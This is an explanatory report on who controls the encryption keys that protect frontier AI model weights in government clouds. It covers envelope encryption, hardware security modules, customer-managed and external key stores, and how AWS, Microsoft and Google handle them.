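# Who holds the encryption keys for frontier model weights in government clouds

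## How stored weights are encrypted and unlocked

A frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its time, consists mainly of its weights, which are numbers set during training that the model uses to compute an answer from a user's input. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Someone who obtains the weights and a description of the model's architecture can run the model without its owner's help or knowledge. Companies therefore encrypt stored weights, and a server needs a key to load them. In a government cloud, the model, the machines and the work usually belong to three different organisations, so it isn't obvious which of them should control that key.

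A government cloud is a group of data centres that a commercial company builds and runs to government security rules. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, offers a Secret Cloud for the classified work of intelligence, defence and civilian agencies. According to AWS's *Amazon to launch second Secret Cloud Region in 2025*, the company opened its first GovCloud region in 2011, an air-gapped Top Secret region (not connected to outside networks) in 2014 and a Secret region in 2017.

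Frontier models now run at several of these levels. AWS announced in *Amazon Bedrock is now available* (2025) that Bedrock, its service for running AI models, had opened in the Secret-East region with Anthropic's Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5. Claude Sonnet 5 reached the unclassified GovCloud in July 2026, according to AWSInsider's *Release Radar* (2026). In May 2026, the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies to put frontier AI on its classified Impact Level 6 and 7 networks, according to Edwards's *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (2026). By September, suppliers and deployment methods differed between workspaces, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). The government therefore has no single arrangement, and each deployment combines a set of parts in its own way.

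The developer trained the model and owns its weights, the cloud host runs the data centre and the services that make the model available, and the agency uses the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call these parties the model owner, the service provider and the data owner. In their account, the developer wants to hide the weights from the other two, the agency wants to hide its prompts and the answers, and the host wants to be able to assure both that it can see neither the weights nor the agency's data. Sometimes one company fills two roles. Amazon, for example, is both developer and host of Nova Lite, which was also part of the Secret-East launch.

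### From the developer's storage to the accelerator

Data can be at rest (on a disk), moving (on a network) or in use (in the memory of a machine computing with it). Ordinary encryption protects data well in the first two states but hardly at all in the third. A weight file passes through all three on its way to an agency.

When training ends, the weights are normally unencrypted in the developer's own storage, where authorised staff and anyone who has broken in can read them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic discuss shielding the weights even from the developer, but only for models dangerous enough to need the highest levels of security.

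The developer next delivers the weights to the host. It can encrypt the file itself and keep control of the key, so that the host cannot read the weights on arrival. Alternatively, it can send the file over an encrypted connection. That encryption ends where the connection ends, so the host receives readable weights and encrypts them again for its own storage. A vendor could truthfully describe the file as encrypted in transit and at rest in either case, so that description does not establish whether the host could read the weights on arrival.

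According to AWS's *Data protection*, Amazon Bedrock has one "Model Deployment Account" per model developer in each region. AWS places a deep copy of the developer's inference and training software in this account, which the Bedrock team owns and operates and the developer cannot access. AWS presents this as a protection for the models' users, because the developer cannot read their prompts or the logs. But the developer also cannot enter the account to inspect or stop its own model. AWS does not specify on that page whose key encrypts the copied weights.

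The encrypted file is fairly safe in storage, because a storage administrator who opens it or a thief who steals the disk gets only unreadable bytes. For this reason, Pattern Labs and Anthropic accept keeping it in ordinary cloud storage, with weaker protection than the machine that will run the model.

When an agency's users need the model, a server fetches the encrypted file, obtains the key, decrypts the weights in its own memory and copies them to the accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. The weights remain readable there for as long as the model is loaded, because multiplying an input by a weight requires the weight's actual value. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on numbers that stay encrypted, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge it too immature for the scale and speed that AI inference demands.

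The agency normally can't read the weights at this stage, since it only sends prompts and receives answers, but the host may be able to. Cohere's *Security Model*, documentation from another AI developer, states that the infrastructure provider "can read anything in host memory" unless the deployment uses confidential computing. Confidential computing combines protected environments, in which the processor isolates and encrypts a running workload to protect it from the machine's operator, with attestation, which is signed evidence from the hardware about what software is running. This protection still had gaps in mid-2025. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a small trusted program that decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerator, but the company said it would for the time being rely on its compute providers to secure the building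 and the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones.

Encryption at rest is still useful because it protects the weights if a disk is stolen or a storage folder is carelessly shared. It does not protect them from a party that controls the machine running the model, because that machine must hold the decrypted weights to run it.

### Twenty small keys and one large one

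In practice, encryption uses two layers of keys, partly because of the weights' size, although the server in the story above "obtains the key" in a single step.

Take a model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each. That makes 10¹² bytes, or one terabyte. The usual cipher for such a job is AES-GCM, which encrypts data with a secret key and also lets the reader detect tampering. AES-GCM cuts a message into 16-byte blocks and numbers them with a 32-bit counter, so a single message can hold at most

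(2³² − 2) × 16 = 2³⁶ − 32 = 68,719,476,704 bytes,

which is a hair under 64 GiB. Smith (2017), in *RFC Errata*, worked back to the same figure from the US standard for the cipher, in order to correct an internet specification that was off by one byte. A terabyte therefore needs at least 15 messages.

Suppose the developer cuts the file into 20 chunks of 50 GB. For each chunk it generates a data key, a random 32-byte number that encrypts the weights themselves. One data key for all 20 would also work, because the ceiling applies to each message and the limit for a whole key is far higher, provided that the starting value for each encryption never repeats. Software often uses much smaller pieces. AWS's encryption library uses 4 KB frames by default, which would split the terabyte into about 244 million pieces.

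The developer now has 20 data keys to protect. Storing them in readable form beside the chunks would let anyone with access to that storage decrypt the weights. So the developer sends each data key to a key service, software that stores keys and uses them on request. The key service encrypts, or "wraps", every data key under a single wrapping key and returns the wrapped copies. The developer stores each one next to its chunk and erases the readable original. This is envelope encryption, and Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* recommends a similar routine of generating data keys locally, storing them wrapped near the data, and, where suitable, using one wrapping key for a whole workload. AWS offers a slight variation in which the key service generates the data key and returns both a readable copy and a wrapped copy.

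Loading the model reverses the procedure:

1. The server fetches the 20 encrypted chunks and the 20 wrapped data keys from storage.
2. It sends the wrapped data keys to the key service and asks for them to be unwrapped.
3. The key service checks whether this server has permission, unwraps the data keys with the wrapping key and returns them.
4. The server decrypts the chunks with the data keys and loads the weights.

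The weights never pass through the key service and are far too large for it. The AWS service encrypts at most 4 KB per request, and Google's at most 64 KiB. In this example, the key service returns only 640 bytes of key material, but the terabyte of weights can't be decrypted without it. Control of a model can therefore depend on who controls one wrapping key.

The two layers also make the wrapping key quick to change, because the key service can unwrap 20 short keys and wrap them again under a new one without re-encrypting the terabyte of weights. Cloud products differ in whether they do this. Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service encryption* explains that its Spanner database re-encrypts the data key when the customer rotates the wrapping key, whereas Cloud Storage applies the new version only to newly created files. A weight file uploaded last year would stay under last year's version.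 If a data key may have leaked, rotating the wrapping key doesn't help, because anyone who kept a readable copy of the data key can still use it. The developer has to encrypt the weights again with a new data key and delete the old encrypted copies.

### What a hardware security module guards

Key services usually protect the wrapping key with a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that generates keys and uses them internally. The US security agencies NSA and CISA, in *Use Secure Cloud Key Management Practices* (2024), recommend validated HSMs for keys that protect highly sensitive data, because an attacker has fewer places to look for a key that is stored and used inside the device. According to AWS, the wrapping keys in its service exist in readable form only inside the HSMs and only while in use, and the service stores them encrypted at other times.

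If the HSM works as its maker claims, nobody can extract the wrapping key, including the host's own engineers, but this protection does not extend to the data keys. AWS's *Generate data keys* states that the service returns data keys for use outside it and does not store, manage or track them afterwards. Once the server in the example has made its 20 requests, the data keys sit in ordinary memory alongside the weights they decrypt, and the HSM has no further role in protecting either.

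An HSM also carries out any request that arrives with valid permission. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that the requirement for an attacker changes from "knowing the key" to "having authorization in the KMS API policy" (KMS stands for key management system, their name for a key service). In their example, an attacker takes over a developer's AWS administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, identifies the wrapping key that protects them, and edits that key's policy to grant himself permission to decrypt. He gets the weights even though the HSM has worked correctly.

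### Five powers that "holding the key" lumps together

In that example, having a key is separate from being allowed to use it. People who ask who "holds the key" to a model may mean either of these, or one of three other things.

In the most literal sense, holding a key means possessing the key material. When a hardware security module (HSM) stores the wrapping key, nobody has it in readable form, so possession depends on who runs the device and whether another copy exists. If a customer generates a key and imports a copy into the host's key service, both the customer and the host possess it. AWS makes the customer responsible for securing and preserving the copy outside the service.

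Whoever writes a key's policy decides who can use the key. Permission to use a key is separate from permission to change who can use it, and Google Cloud assigns the two to different identities when it sets up keys automatically. This separation is useful, but an administrator who isn't allowed to decrypt anything and can edit the policy could, with a single edit, gain permission to decrypt everything the key protects.

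A key's administrator can revoke access by withdrawing one server's permission, disabling the key for everybody, or ordering its destruction. The first two are reversible. NSA and CISA warn that a deleted key often spends some time in a pending state, during which the customer may be able to recover it, and that hosts frequently guarantee final erasure only after several months. All three methods block the next request to unwrap a data key, but a service that already has the data key in memory can keep running for a while, as AWS acknowledges of its own products.

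Google Cloud protects customers from accidental data loss by taking hourly snapshots of the store that holds their encrypted keys, keeping the snapshots for four days, and making a full backup every day. But a party that can restore a destroyed key can also undo a revocation, and other parties depend on it for recovery. If the wrapping key is permanently lost, the developer normally still has the original weights and can encrypt a fresh copy under a new key. The agency has no original, so it has no model from that deployment until the developer delivers another copy.

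Finally, a usage log records requests to the key service. NSA and CISA advise organisations to check regularly where, how and by whom their keys are used. Access to the log varies with the type of key. Google Cloud, for example, lets customers log the use of keys they manage, but not of the default keys that Google manages for them. Even a complete log doesn't show how the readable data keys are used, because that happens outside the key service. The log entries for a normal model start could look the same whether or not somebody then copied the weights out of the server's memory.

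These powers can sit with different parties in the same deployment. The host might run the HSM while the developer writes the policy and the agency reads the log. A 2026 dispute suggests that the developer may keep few of these powers. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic*, reported that the company had told a federal appeals court it had no visibility into its technology once the Pentagon had deployed it, no technical ability to control it and no kill switch. Anthropic was thus claiming to have neither the log nor the power to revoke. It had a strong reason to stress its powerlessness, since it was a litigant and the Pentagon was accusing it of meddling in military uses of its models. But the claim fits what AWS has published about Bedrock, where the developer cannot enter the account that holds its model.

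### Which customer manages a "customer-managed key"?

Cloud hosts sell much of this control as customer-managed keys, which are keys in the host's key service whose permissions, rotation and deletion the customer sets. The name assumes what Google Cloud calls its "fundamental premise", that customers own their data and should control how it is used. The assumption holds for a hospital storing patient records or an agency storing its own files. In these cases, "customer" can only mean one party, because the same organization pays the host, owns the encrypted data and depends on it.

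The developer owns the encrypted model weights, and the agency depends on them. Either may be a customer of the cloud host, and each may have keys there, so "customer-managed keys" can refer to either party's keys. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a key service in a cloud account belonging to the model owner, so in their case the customer managing the key is the developer. When an AI service offered to government buyers supports customer-managed keys, the customer is presumably the agency, and the keys may well cover only what the agency has put in, such as prompts, documents and stored results. NVIDIA proposes the same division for models that run on a client's premises, where the model's provider keeps exclusive control of the weights and the client controls the inputs and where the outputs go.

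An agency could therefore have full control of a customer-managed key and still have no control over whether the model loads. It is easy to assume otherwise because some products do let a customer encrypt a model. AWS's *Fulfill prerequisites to copy models*, for example, explains how a customer can share a model encrypted with its own key by editing the key's policy so that the receiving account can decrypt the model. Such a customer does control a set of weights, typically those of a version it has adapted with its own data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that an organisation that adapts a base model on proprietary data may count as the model's owner. If an agency adapts a model, its key may govern the adapted version while someone else's key governs the original. A contract that promises customer-managed keys is unclear unless it specifies which customer holds the keys and which files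 they encrypt.

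## Keys kept in the cloud host's own key service

The simplest place to keep a wrapping key is the host's own key service, because the servers that will need the key can already reach it. A customer could instead encrypt everything with its own keys before uploading it, but NSA and CISA point out that this works for almost nothing except storage, since other cloud services need readable data. To run a model, for example, the host's server needs readable weights, and therefore readable data keys. It gets those data keys under all four of the arrangements that keep the wrapping key in the host's data centres.

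The customer's degree of control up to that moment varies. The customer here is whoever owns the key, which could be the developer or the agency.

| Arrangement | Who has the wrapping key | Who sets its policy | Who can revoke it | Who can restore it | Who can read the usage log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host-managed key | Host | Host | Host | Host | Host |
| Customer-managed key | Host, inside its HSMs | Customer | Customer | Mainly the host | Customer and host |
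| Imported key | Customer and host | Customer | Customer | Customer, from its own copy | Customer and host |
| Dedicated HSM | Customer, in a device in the host's building | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer; the host sees little of the HSM's own log |

The host can also stop decryption under any of these arrangements by refusing to run the service, even where the customer holds the formal power to revoke.

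### Keys the host manages

Host-managed keys are usually the default. When a customer of Amazon Bedrock trains a model further on its own data, Bedrock encrypts the resulting model with an "AWS owned key" unless the customer chooses otherwise. According to AWS's *Encryption of custom models*, the customer can't view, manage or use such a key, or audit its use. Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, also uses Microsoft-managed keys by default, according to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service encryption of data at rest*.

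Suppose a server needs one of the 20 data keys that protect the terabyte of weights in the earlier example. The host's software sends the wrapped data key to the key service, which checks the request against a policy the host wrote. An HSM unwraps the data key, and the service returns it to the server. The customer has no part in this and sees no record of it.

The customer therefore has none of the five powers. Encryption still protects the weights if someone steals a disk, and the customer can't lose the key through its own carelessness. Whether the host's staff could decrypt the weights depends entirely on the host's internal rules and how well its systems enforce them.

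### Customer-managed keys

The customer writes the policy for a customer-managed key, but the host's software still has to use the key, often when nobody at the customer is available to approve each use. AWS solves this with a grant, a standing permission to use a key for certain operations.

When a customer starts a job to create a custom model and specifies its own key, Bedrock requests a primary grant from the key service. The grant lets Bedrock generate and decrypt data keys as long as the custom model remains in use. Bedrock uses the primary grant to create narrower secondary grants for single tasks, such as copying the model or reserving capacity to run it, and each secondary grant ends with its task.

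The encrypted custom model sits in a storage bucket that AWS controls, according to AWS's *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization*. When the customer asks Bedrock to run the model, Bedrock sends the wrapped data key to the key service. The key service confirms that the grant is valid, has an HSM unwrap the data key, and returns it to Bedrock in readable form. Nobody at the customer approves this particular request, because somebody in effect approved it when the original job began.

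Bedrock also uses the customer's key to control which of the customer's own users can use a custom model. It stores a small piece of encrypted data next to the model and checks whether the role requesting access has permission to decrypt it. One key policy therefore governs access to the model for both Bedrock and the customer's users.

The customer can end Bedrock's access to the custom model by revoking the grant or editing the policy. It can also restrict the key to requests that come through Bedrock, as AWS recommends, so that someone who steals an employee's credentials can't unwrap a data key by calling the key service directly. NSA and CISA advise customers to list each permitted operation by name, because hosts add new operations to their key services over time, and a policy that permits "all operations" may permit more next year than it does today.

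AWS's sample usage log entry shows the customer which of its roles started the job, when Bedrock contacted the key service and what it requested. It gives Bedrock's general address as the source, so the customer can tell which service made the request but not which machine.

Microsoft's design is similar. The customer stores its key in Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's key service, and permits its Azure OpenAI resource to read the key's details and use the key to encrypt and decrypt data keys. A customer that puts a firewall around its vault must let trusted Microsoft services through.

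According to AWS's *Key stores*, the company designed its key service so that nobody, including its own employees, can retrieve a customer's readable keys or use them without the customer's permission. Even if that is true, the customer has given Bedrock permission, and AWS writes Bedrock's software. AWS could therefore change Bedrock to request the same data key under the same grant and do something else with the decrypted model. AWS's internal controls might stop an individual engineer from doing this, but a customer's key policy can't.

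### Why importing a key adds little secrecy

To import a key, the customer generates it outside the host's key service, perhaps in its own HSM, creates an empty key entry at the host and loads a copy of the key into that entry. NSA and CISA call this "bring your own key". Microsoft uses the same phrase for all customer-managed keys, including those its own vault generates, so an agency can't tell from the phrase alone where a key came from.

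Once the copy is in place, decryption works as before. The server sends a wrapped data key, the host's HSM unwraps it with the imported wrapping key, and the readable data key goes back to the server. AWS describes the performance of the two kinds of key as indistinguishable, which makes sense because the same service does the same work.

A key that a customer generates itself and imports is usually no better hidden from the host than one generated in the host's HSMs. AWS says that nobody can extract a wrapping key from its HSMs. If that is true, a key generated there is already secret from AWS's staff, and if it is false, the staff can extract an imported key too, because the HSMs have a working copy of it. Importing helps with secrecy mainly if the host generates keys badly, for example with a faulty source of random numbers. A customer worried about this can instead verify that the host's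 method conforms to the federal specification for random number generation, as NSA and CISA recommend.

Better reasons to import a key are that the customer can set an expiry date or delete the host's copy immediately, and can later reload the key from its own backup. A developer might value this because it could withdraw the key from one deployment without permanently destroying anything. It would still rely on the host to delete its copy, and on the host's server not to have kept the data keys.

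The customer also has to look after the backup of the key, and AWS doesn't offer automatic rotation for imported keys. AWS recommends importing to customers who need to "demonstrate control over the key material", and mentions compliance benefits. That seems about right, since an auditor may well care where a key came from even when its origin doesn't affect who can use it.

### A dedicated HSM in the host's building

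A customer can go further and rent its own HSM. In the arrangement NSA and CISA describe, the host supplies the rack space, power, network connection and physical security, and the customer configures and maintains the device. The agencies call this arrangement rare and say that large organisations generally use it to satisfy regulations.

AWS sells these devices under the name CloudHSM and can connect a cluster of them to its ordinary key service. When a request for a data key arrives, the key service checks it against the customer's policy and forwards it to the customer's cluster, where an HSM unwraps the key. The decrypted key then goes back to the host's server.

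The customer now has all five powers, as long as it has the staff to exercise them. It administers the device that contains the wrapping key and can lock everyone else out. AWS acknowledges that it has limited visibility into the configuration and logs of a customer's cluster, which restricts its ability to fix problems there. This is inconvenient during an outage, but it is also a major benefit, because AWS can't easily administer the device without the customer's knowledge.

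The host still controls the building, power and network, so it can cut off the HSM even if it can't read the key inside. It also runs the server that receives the data key, so a dedicated HSM protects the wrapping key better than it protects the model.

AWS warns that CloudHSM key stores handle few requests per second and aren't suitable for services that call the key service constantly. Loading weights should require far fewer requests, since one server in the running example makes only 20. A thousand servers starting together would make 20,000, which might cause a queue, but the developer could cut that to 1,000 by using one data key for all the chunks.

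AWS says that all its key stores are equally secure and recommends custom ones, which are more trouble, only to customers whose regulations require them. NSA and CISA write that a customer can expect only limited assurance when the host entirely controls the cryptographic equipment. I read these as compatible, because renting an HSM has some benefit for customers who want to rely less on AWS's account of its own HSMs, but little for those who accept it.

 

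The agencies also warn that the extra control a dedicated HSM gives may be a risk if the customer lacks the resources to manage the device properly.

### Sharing an HSM with strangers

HSMs in a host's data centre differ in who else uses them. NSA and CISA distinguish three kinds in their guidance of March 2024.

- **Shared:** many customers use the same device, and the host's software keeps their keys apart. An attacker who finds a flaw in that software could sign up as an ordinary customer and use it to reach someone else's data.
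- **Partitioned:** each customer has a section of the device with its own administrators, access rules and data. The separation is logical and not physical, so one customer might read another's keys through a side channel, meaning clues that leak from the hardware as it works. The agencies advise turning off any feature that lets customers run their own code on the device.
- **Dedicated:** one customer has the whole device, which removes both of these risks and leaves that customer with all the administration.

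AWS describes the HSMs behind its standard key service as a "tenant-agnostic fleet", so they count as shared. A government cloud narrows the range of customers sharing them but does not reserve them for one customer. AWS offers its GovCloud models to federal agencies, other public bodies and companies with the same compliance requirements.

A dedicated hardware security module (HSM) adds protection against the host's other customers. This may be more useful for a frontier model than for most data, because a single stolen wrapping key could unlock the entire model for anyone who also had the encrypted files. But another customer would need both the key and the files, and a dedicated HSM does not protect the unencrypted weights on the host's server.

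### What a FIPS 140-3 certificate covers

Hosts often cite FIPS 140-3 to support their claims about HSMs. This is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, which are the hardware or software components that perform encryption and protect keys. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a programme that validates modules against the standard. AWS reports that its key service uses HSMs validated at Level 3, the second-highest of four levels.

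Validation is independent evidence that a particular module met the standard. The certificate gives an overall level and lists any exceptions, so a buyer should read the exceptions as well as the level. NSA and CISA say that the level should suit the sensitivity of the data, and that FedRAMP, the federal programme for authorising cloud services, checks this when it approves a platform.

The certificate covers only the module, not the whole service around it. It doesn't show who may edit a key's policy, whether the host's staff follow their rules, or what a server does with a data key after receiving it. In the earlier example, a validated HSM would still have unwrapped the data keys for the attacker once the key's policy had been edited. Validation also doesn't show who administers the HSM, since a host could put the same model of device in a shared fleet or rent it to one customer.

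Microsoft's encryption page describes Azure OpenAI's data encryption as "FIPS 140-2 compliant", which refers to the previous version of the standard. A vendor can describe its own encryption as "compliant", whereas a validated module has a certificate that anyone can look up in NIST's database.

### Amazon Bedrock: AWS has the weights, but whose key?

On Bedrock, AWS keeps the base weights (the model's weights as the developer supplied them) in deployment accounts that AWS runs and developers can't enter. The same design extends to GovCloud. According to AWS's *Run NVIDIA Nemotron and OpenAI GPT OSS models on Amazon Bedrock*, the engine that serves those models in GovCloud combines isolated deployment accounts with "zero operator access", which is meant to prevent AWS staff from seeing customer data.

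Those models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and it hardly matters who holds their keys. Key custody matters much more for the proprietary GPT models. AWS (2026) announced in June that these run on the same engine, Mantle, and were approved in GovCloud at FedRAMP High and the Pentagon's Impact Levels 4 and 5.

An agency's customer-managed key does not appear to cover these base weights. AWS's *Data encryption* lists what a customer can encrypt with its own key through Bedrock: custom models and the jobs that create them, agents, documents being loaded into a knowledge base, and model evaluations. Base models aren't on the list. An agency can also use its own key for weights it imports into AWS, but only if it already has those weights.

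Even for a custom model, it is a little unclear how much the customer controls. AWS says that Bedrock encrypts the "model artifacts", which could be a complete set of adjusted weights or a much smaller file of changes that Bedrock combines with the base model when the model runs. In the second case, the agency's key would protect only the changes.

Who controls the key to the base weights is harder to establish. Poolside, which develops coding models, states that its models are encrypted at rest inside a Bedrock deployment account. AWS does not say in its documentation on data protection and custom models which key encrypts base models. AWS presumably controls that key, since it owns the account and has to load the models whenever demand rises. But AWS lets a key's owner give another account permission to use it, so a developer could in principle keep the wrapping key and let Bedrock use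 it under a private agreement. Anthropic stated in court that it had no kill switch for the Pentagon's deployment, which is some evidence that it had no such agreement.

AWS has published more about what its staff can access than about its keys. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* describes machines that have no remote login tools and accept only signed and verified software updates. The components that handle the weights also produce attestations of the software they run. In *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, Wilson (2026) says that no person or system can access the memory of the underlying servers. Wilson is an AWS vice president, but he cites a 2023 review of the Nitro design by the security company NCC Group, which he says affirmed all of AWS's claims about it.

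That review predates Mantle, which AWS launched in 2025. More importantly, these measures constrain individual employees more than they constrain the company. AWS presumably decides which software updates to sign, so it could in theory approve one that handled the weights differently. The design is therefore more reassuring to a developer worried about a dishonest technician than to one worried about an order from AWS's management or from a government with authority over AWS.

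Prompts and answers are also an exception. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, unless the customer qualifies for an exemption, and its staff may review what an automated classifier flags. AWS plans to let customers in one programme encrypt this stored traffic with their own keys. AWS says its services vary by region, so the rules may differ in GovCloud, but an agency shouldn't assume its existing key covers every stored prompt.

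### Azure OpenAI: a key with nothing to encrypt

Microsoft holds the weights of the OpenAI models it serves. It says it hosts Azure OpenAI entirely on its own servers, with no connection to the model's developer while the model runs. According to Microsoft's *Securing generative AI models on Azure AI Foundry* (2025), model developers, including "close partners like OpenAI", have no access to the hosted models. In Azure Government, Microsoft also sells and supports the models itself.

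If these statements are correct and there is no connection to OpenAI, a server loading a GPT model can't require authorization from a key service on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI might still own a key inside Azure, but the simpler explanation is that Microsoft controls the key, as it does by default for other data in the service. Microsoft's encryption page doesn't confirm this, because it covers only training data and fine-tuned models, which are also what a customer-managed key protects.

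Microsoft stated in 2025 that none of the Azure OpenAI features enabled in Azure Government stored customer data at rest. Agencies could still turn on customer-managed keys to apply the same policies as in the commercial cloud, and the keys would take effect if Microsoft later added features that stored data. An agency could therefore have truthfully reported that it used customer-managed keys with Azure OpenAI while those keys encrypted nothing.

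That has probably changed. Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026) announced in September that GPT-5.6 and the Foundry Agent Service, a product for building AI agents, were available in Azure Government. Microsoft's *Azure AI Foundry Agent Service frequently asked questions* explains that the agent service stores conversations and uploaded files, and that the basic setup uses storage managed by Microsoft. Agencies now have more reason to care about a customer-managed key, but the key would protect their own data, not the model's weights.

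An agency that buys a model through Microsoft can't assume that Microsoft holds the weights or the key. Microsoft describes the Claude models in Foundry as third-party models that Anthropic operates on infrastructure outside Azure's direct control. NSA and CISA also warn that one host may obtain its key service from another without announcing it. They advise customers to ask whether the host alone owns and manages its key service.

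### Gemini in Google's cloud and in the agency's building

Google both develops Gemini and hosts it on Google Cloud, so no separate developer needs protection from the host. Much like a Bedrock customer, an agency using Gemini still needs to know whether a customer-managed key covers the base model or only the agency's own data.

Google Distributed Cloud lets an agency run Google's cloud software and Gemini on machines in its own building, without an outside connection if necessary. The agency's staff could then remove the disks that hold the encrypted weights. Google has a reason to keep the wrapping key from them, while the agency has a reason to make sure the model will load after a restart without Google's approval. An agency should agree with Google in advance on which key protects the base weights and who can use it when the site is offline.

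### Classified regions

The documentation from AWS and Microsoft is least informative about classified regions, where the stakes are highest. Directions on Microsoft (2024), a roadmap updated in August 2026, reports that GPT-5.2 is available in Azure's Secret and Top Secret clouds and that virtual machines with encrypted memory are available in all of Azure's government clouds. It does not establish whether Microsoft uses these machines to protect GPT-5.2's weights or who controls the key. Microsoft's page on Azure OpenAI for government covers the regions in Arizona and Virginia, and AWS's description of Mantle for government covers GovCloud. Neither describes who keeps the keys in a classified region.

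A server in an air-gapped region can't contact a key service that a developer runs on the public internet, so whatever key unlocks the weights must be available inside the region. The developer could still control that key through cleared staff or a device installed on site. Otherwise, the host or the government controls it. An agency can ask for a written statement of who controls the key, and NSA and CISA already recommend that service agreements describe the host's key management policies and how the host is isolated from keys that customers control.

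## Keys kept outside the cloud host

A customer that never wants the host to have the wrapping key can keep it in its own building or with a company it trusts more. Under this arrangement, called hold-your-own-key, the host has to ask whoever holds the key whenever it needs a data key unwrapped. The usual implementation is an external key store, a connection through which the host's key service sends those requests to a key manager that the customer or that company runs.

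Vendors tend to use the two terms interchangeably. AWS's *External key stores* calls what an external key store does "hold your own keys". Thales, which sells key managers, calls the keys it creates for these stores "HYOK keys" in its *AWS External Key Store Resources*, and uses the same label for Google's equivalent in its *Google Cloud External Key Manager Resources*. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, prefers "customer controlled key store", according to SC Media's *Cloud Security Alliance offers tips for using a customer controlled key store*.

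A customer can use an external key store and still have its key inside AWS. Thales supports a set-up in which its key manager runs in the customer's private network on AWS and supplies the key. AWS defines an external key manager as one outside AWS, but in this set-up the key sits in an AWS data centre. A developer can also hold its own key without an external key store, by running a key service that the model's servers call directly. A buyer therefore can't tell from the product name where the key material is or who runs the machine that uses it, and needs to ask about both.

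### Encrypting files before upload

The older way to keep a key from the host is to encrypt files before uploading them. NSA and CISA point out that this suits little except storage. It protects weights during delivery but doesn't solve the problem of loading them, because a server must eventually receive the data keys and somebody must decide whether to send them.

An external key store automates that decision. AWS's storage and computing services can use an external key wherever they accept an ordinary customer-managed key, so the customer can still use those services conveniently, but the services process the data in readable form.

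### One request through AWS's external key store

Suppose the terabyte of weights from the earlier example is in AWS storage, with its 20 data keys wrapped under a key in an external key store. Loading the model starts this sequence for each data key:

1. The cloud service that runs the model sends the wrapped data key to AWS's key service.
2. The key service checks the key's policy, as it would for any customer-managed key. It then signs a request and sends it to a proxy, together with the wrapped data key and the ID of the external key.
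3. The proxy is a program that the key's outside holder supplies and runs. It verifies the signature, applies any rules the holder has added, and translates the request for the holder's key manager.
4. The external key manager decrypts what it has received and returns the result through the proxy. The external key never leaves the manager.
5. The key service finishes the decryption and returns a readable data key to the cloud service.

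The last step is necessary because AWS uses what it calls double encryption. To wrap a data key, AWS's key service first encrypts it with its own key material, which stays in AWS's HSMs, then sends the result to the external manager to encrypt again. During decryption, the external manager removes the outer layer, then AWS removes the inner one. Neither the proxy nor the manager ever has the readable data key.

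Double encryption protects the data key in transit between AWS and the outside holder. It also limits the damage if somebody steals the credential that AWS uses to sign requests, because a thief who got the proxy to remove the outer layer would still have to get through the inner one. But it also means that the outside holder can't decrypt a data key without AWS, even though it has the external key. If someone deletes the corresponding key entry at AWS, the holder can't recreate it, because each entry has unique metadata that AWS builds into the encrypted data. Under "hold your own key", either the holder or the host can therefore block decryption.

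### What the holder can refuse, and on whose word

The simplest way to refuse is to turn off the proxy, which AWS called "a kill switch you control" when it launched the product. At least for new loads, the proxy would have given Anthropic the kill switch that the company told a court it lacked at the Pentagon.

The key holder can also choose which requests to allow. According to AWS's *Control access to your external key store*, each request identifies the caller, the key, the operation and, if there is one, the AWS service making the request for the caller. A developer could configure its proxy to unwrap data keys only for one account and only through one service. If the proxy rejects a request, the operation at AWS fails. These rules are separate from the key policy, so an attacker who edited the policy to give himself access would still have to pass the proxy's checks.

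That is a real improvement over a key in the host's own key service, but all the information about a request comes from AWS. The signature shows that the request came from AWS's key service, but not that it describes the caller accurately. The listed fields contain no evidence about the software running on the machine that will receive the data key. The proxy can therefore approve a request based on a false description, even if its rule is strict.

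The proxy could once also check the sender with mutual TLS, in which both ends of a connection present certificates. Google's Chrome browser programme then changed its rules for public certificate authorities, and AWS could no longer obtain a suitable certificate. Since 15 June 2026, a proxy that requires mutual TLS can't communicate with AWS's key service, so proxies have to rely on the signed requests alone to check the sender.

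The holder can log every request at both the proxy and the key manager. This gives a developer its own record of when the model's keys were in use, which the host can't edit. Like the host's log, this record doesn't cover what happens after the data key is released.

### A quarter of a second to decide

Cloud hosts limit how long they will wait for a response from a key manager in another building. AWS requires encryption and decryption requests to finish within 250 milliseconds, according to Thales' *AWS XKS Performance Summary*. To leave a margin, AWS recommends a network round trip of 35 milliseconds or less. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a manager that meets this recommendation can be at most 3,500 kilometres away, and in practice must be a good deal closer. If the manager uses a separate HSM, Thales recommends keeping the round trip between them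 to 25 milliseconds.

AWS's *Request quotas* also sets a limit of 1,800 requests per second for each external key store. AWS's documentation is inconsistent about whether customers can have this limit raised. A table marks it as fixed, but the text rules out adjustments only for CloudHSM key stores.

Neither limit is much of an obstacle to loading model weights. A server that made its 20 requests in sequence, at the full 250 milliseconds each, would wait five seconds, while reading a terabyte from storage at 10 gigabytes per second takes 100 seconds. If a thousand servers started at once, their 20,000 requests would need at least 11 seconds at the permitted rate. The limits matter far more for a busy database that requests keys all day.

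Nobody can review and approve an individual request in a quarter of a second, so whoever holds the key has to write the rules beforehand. A cautious developer could leave the key disabled and enable it only for a planned start. But a server that crashed at night would then stay down until someone was awake to enable the key. Problems like this make hosts wary of external keys.

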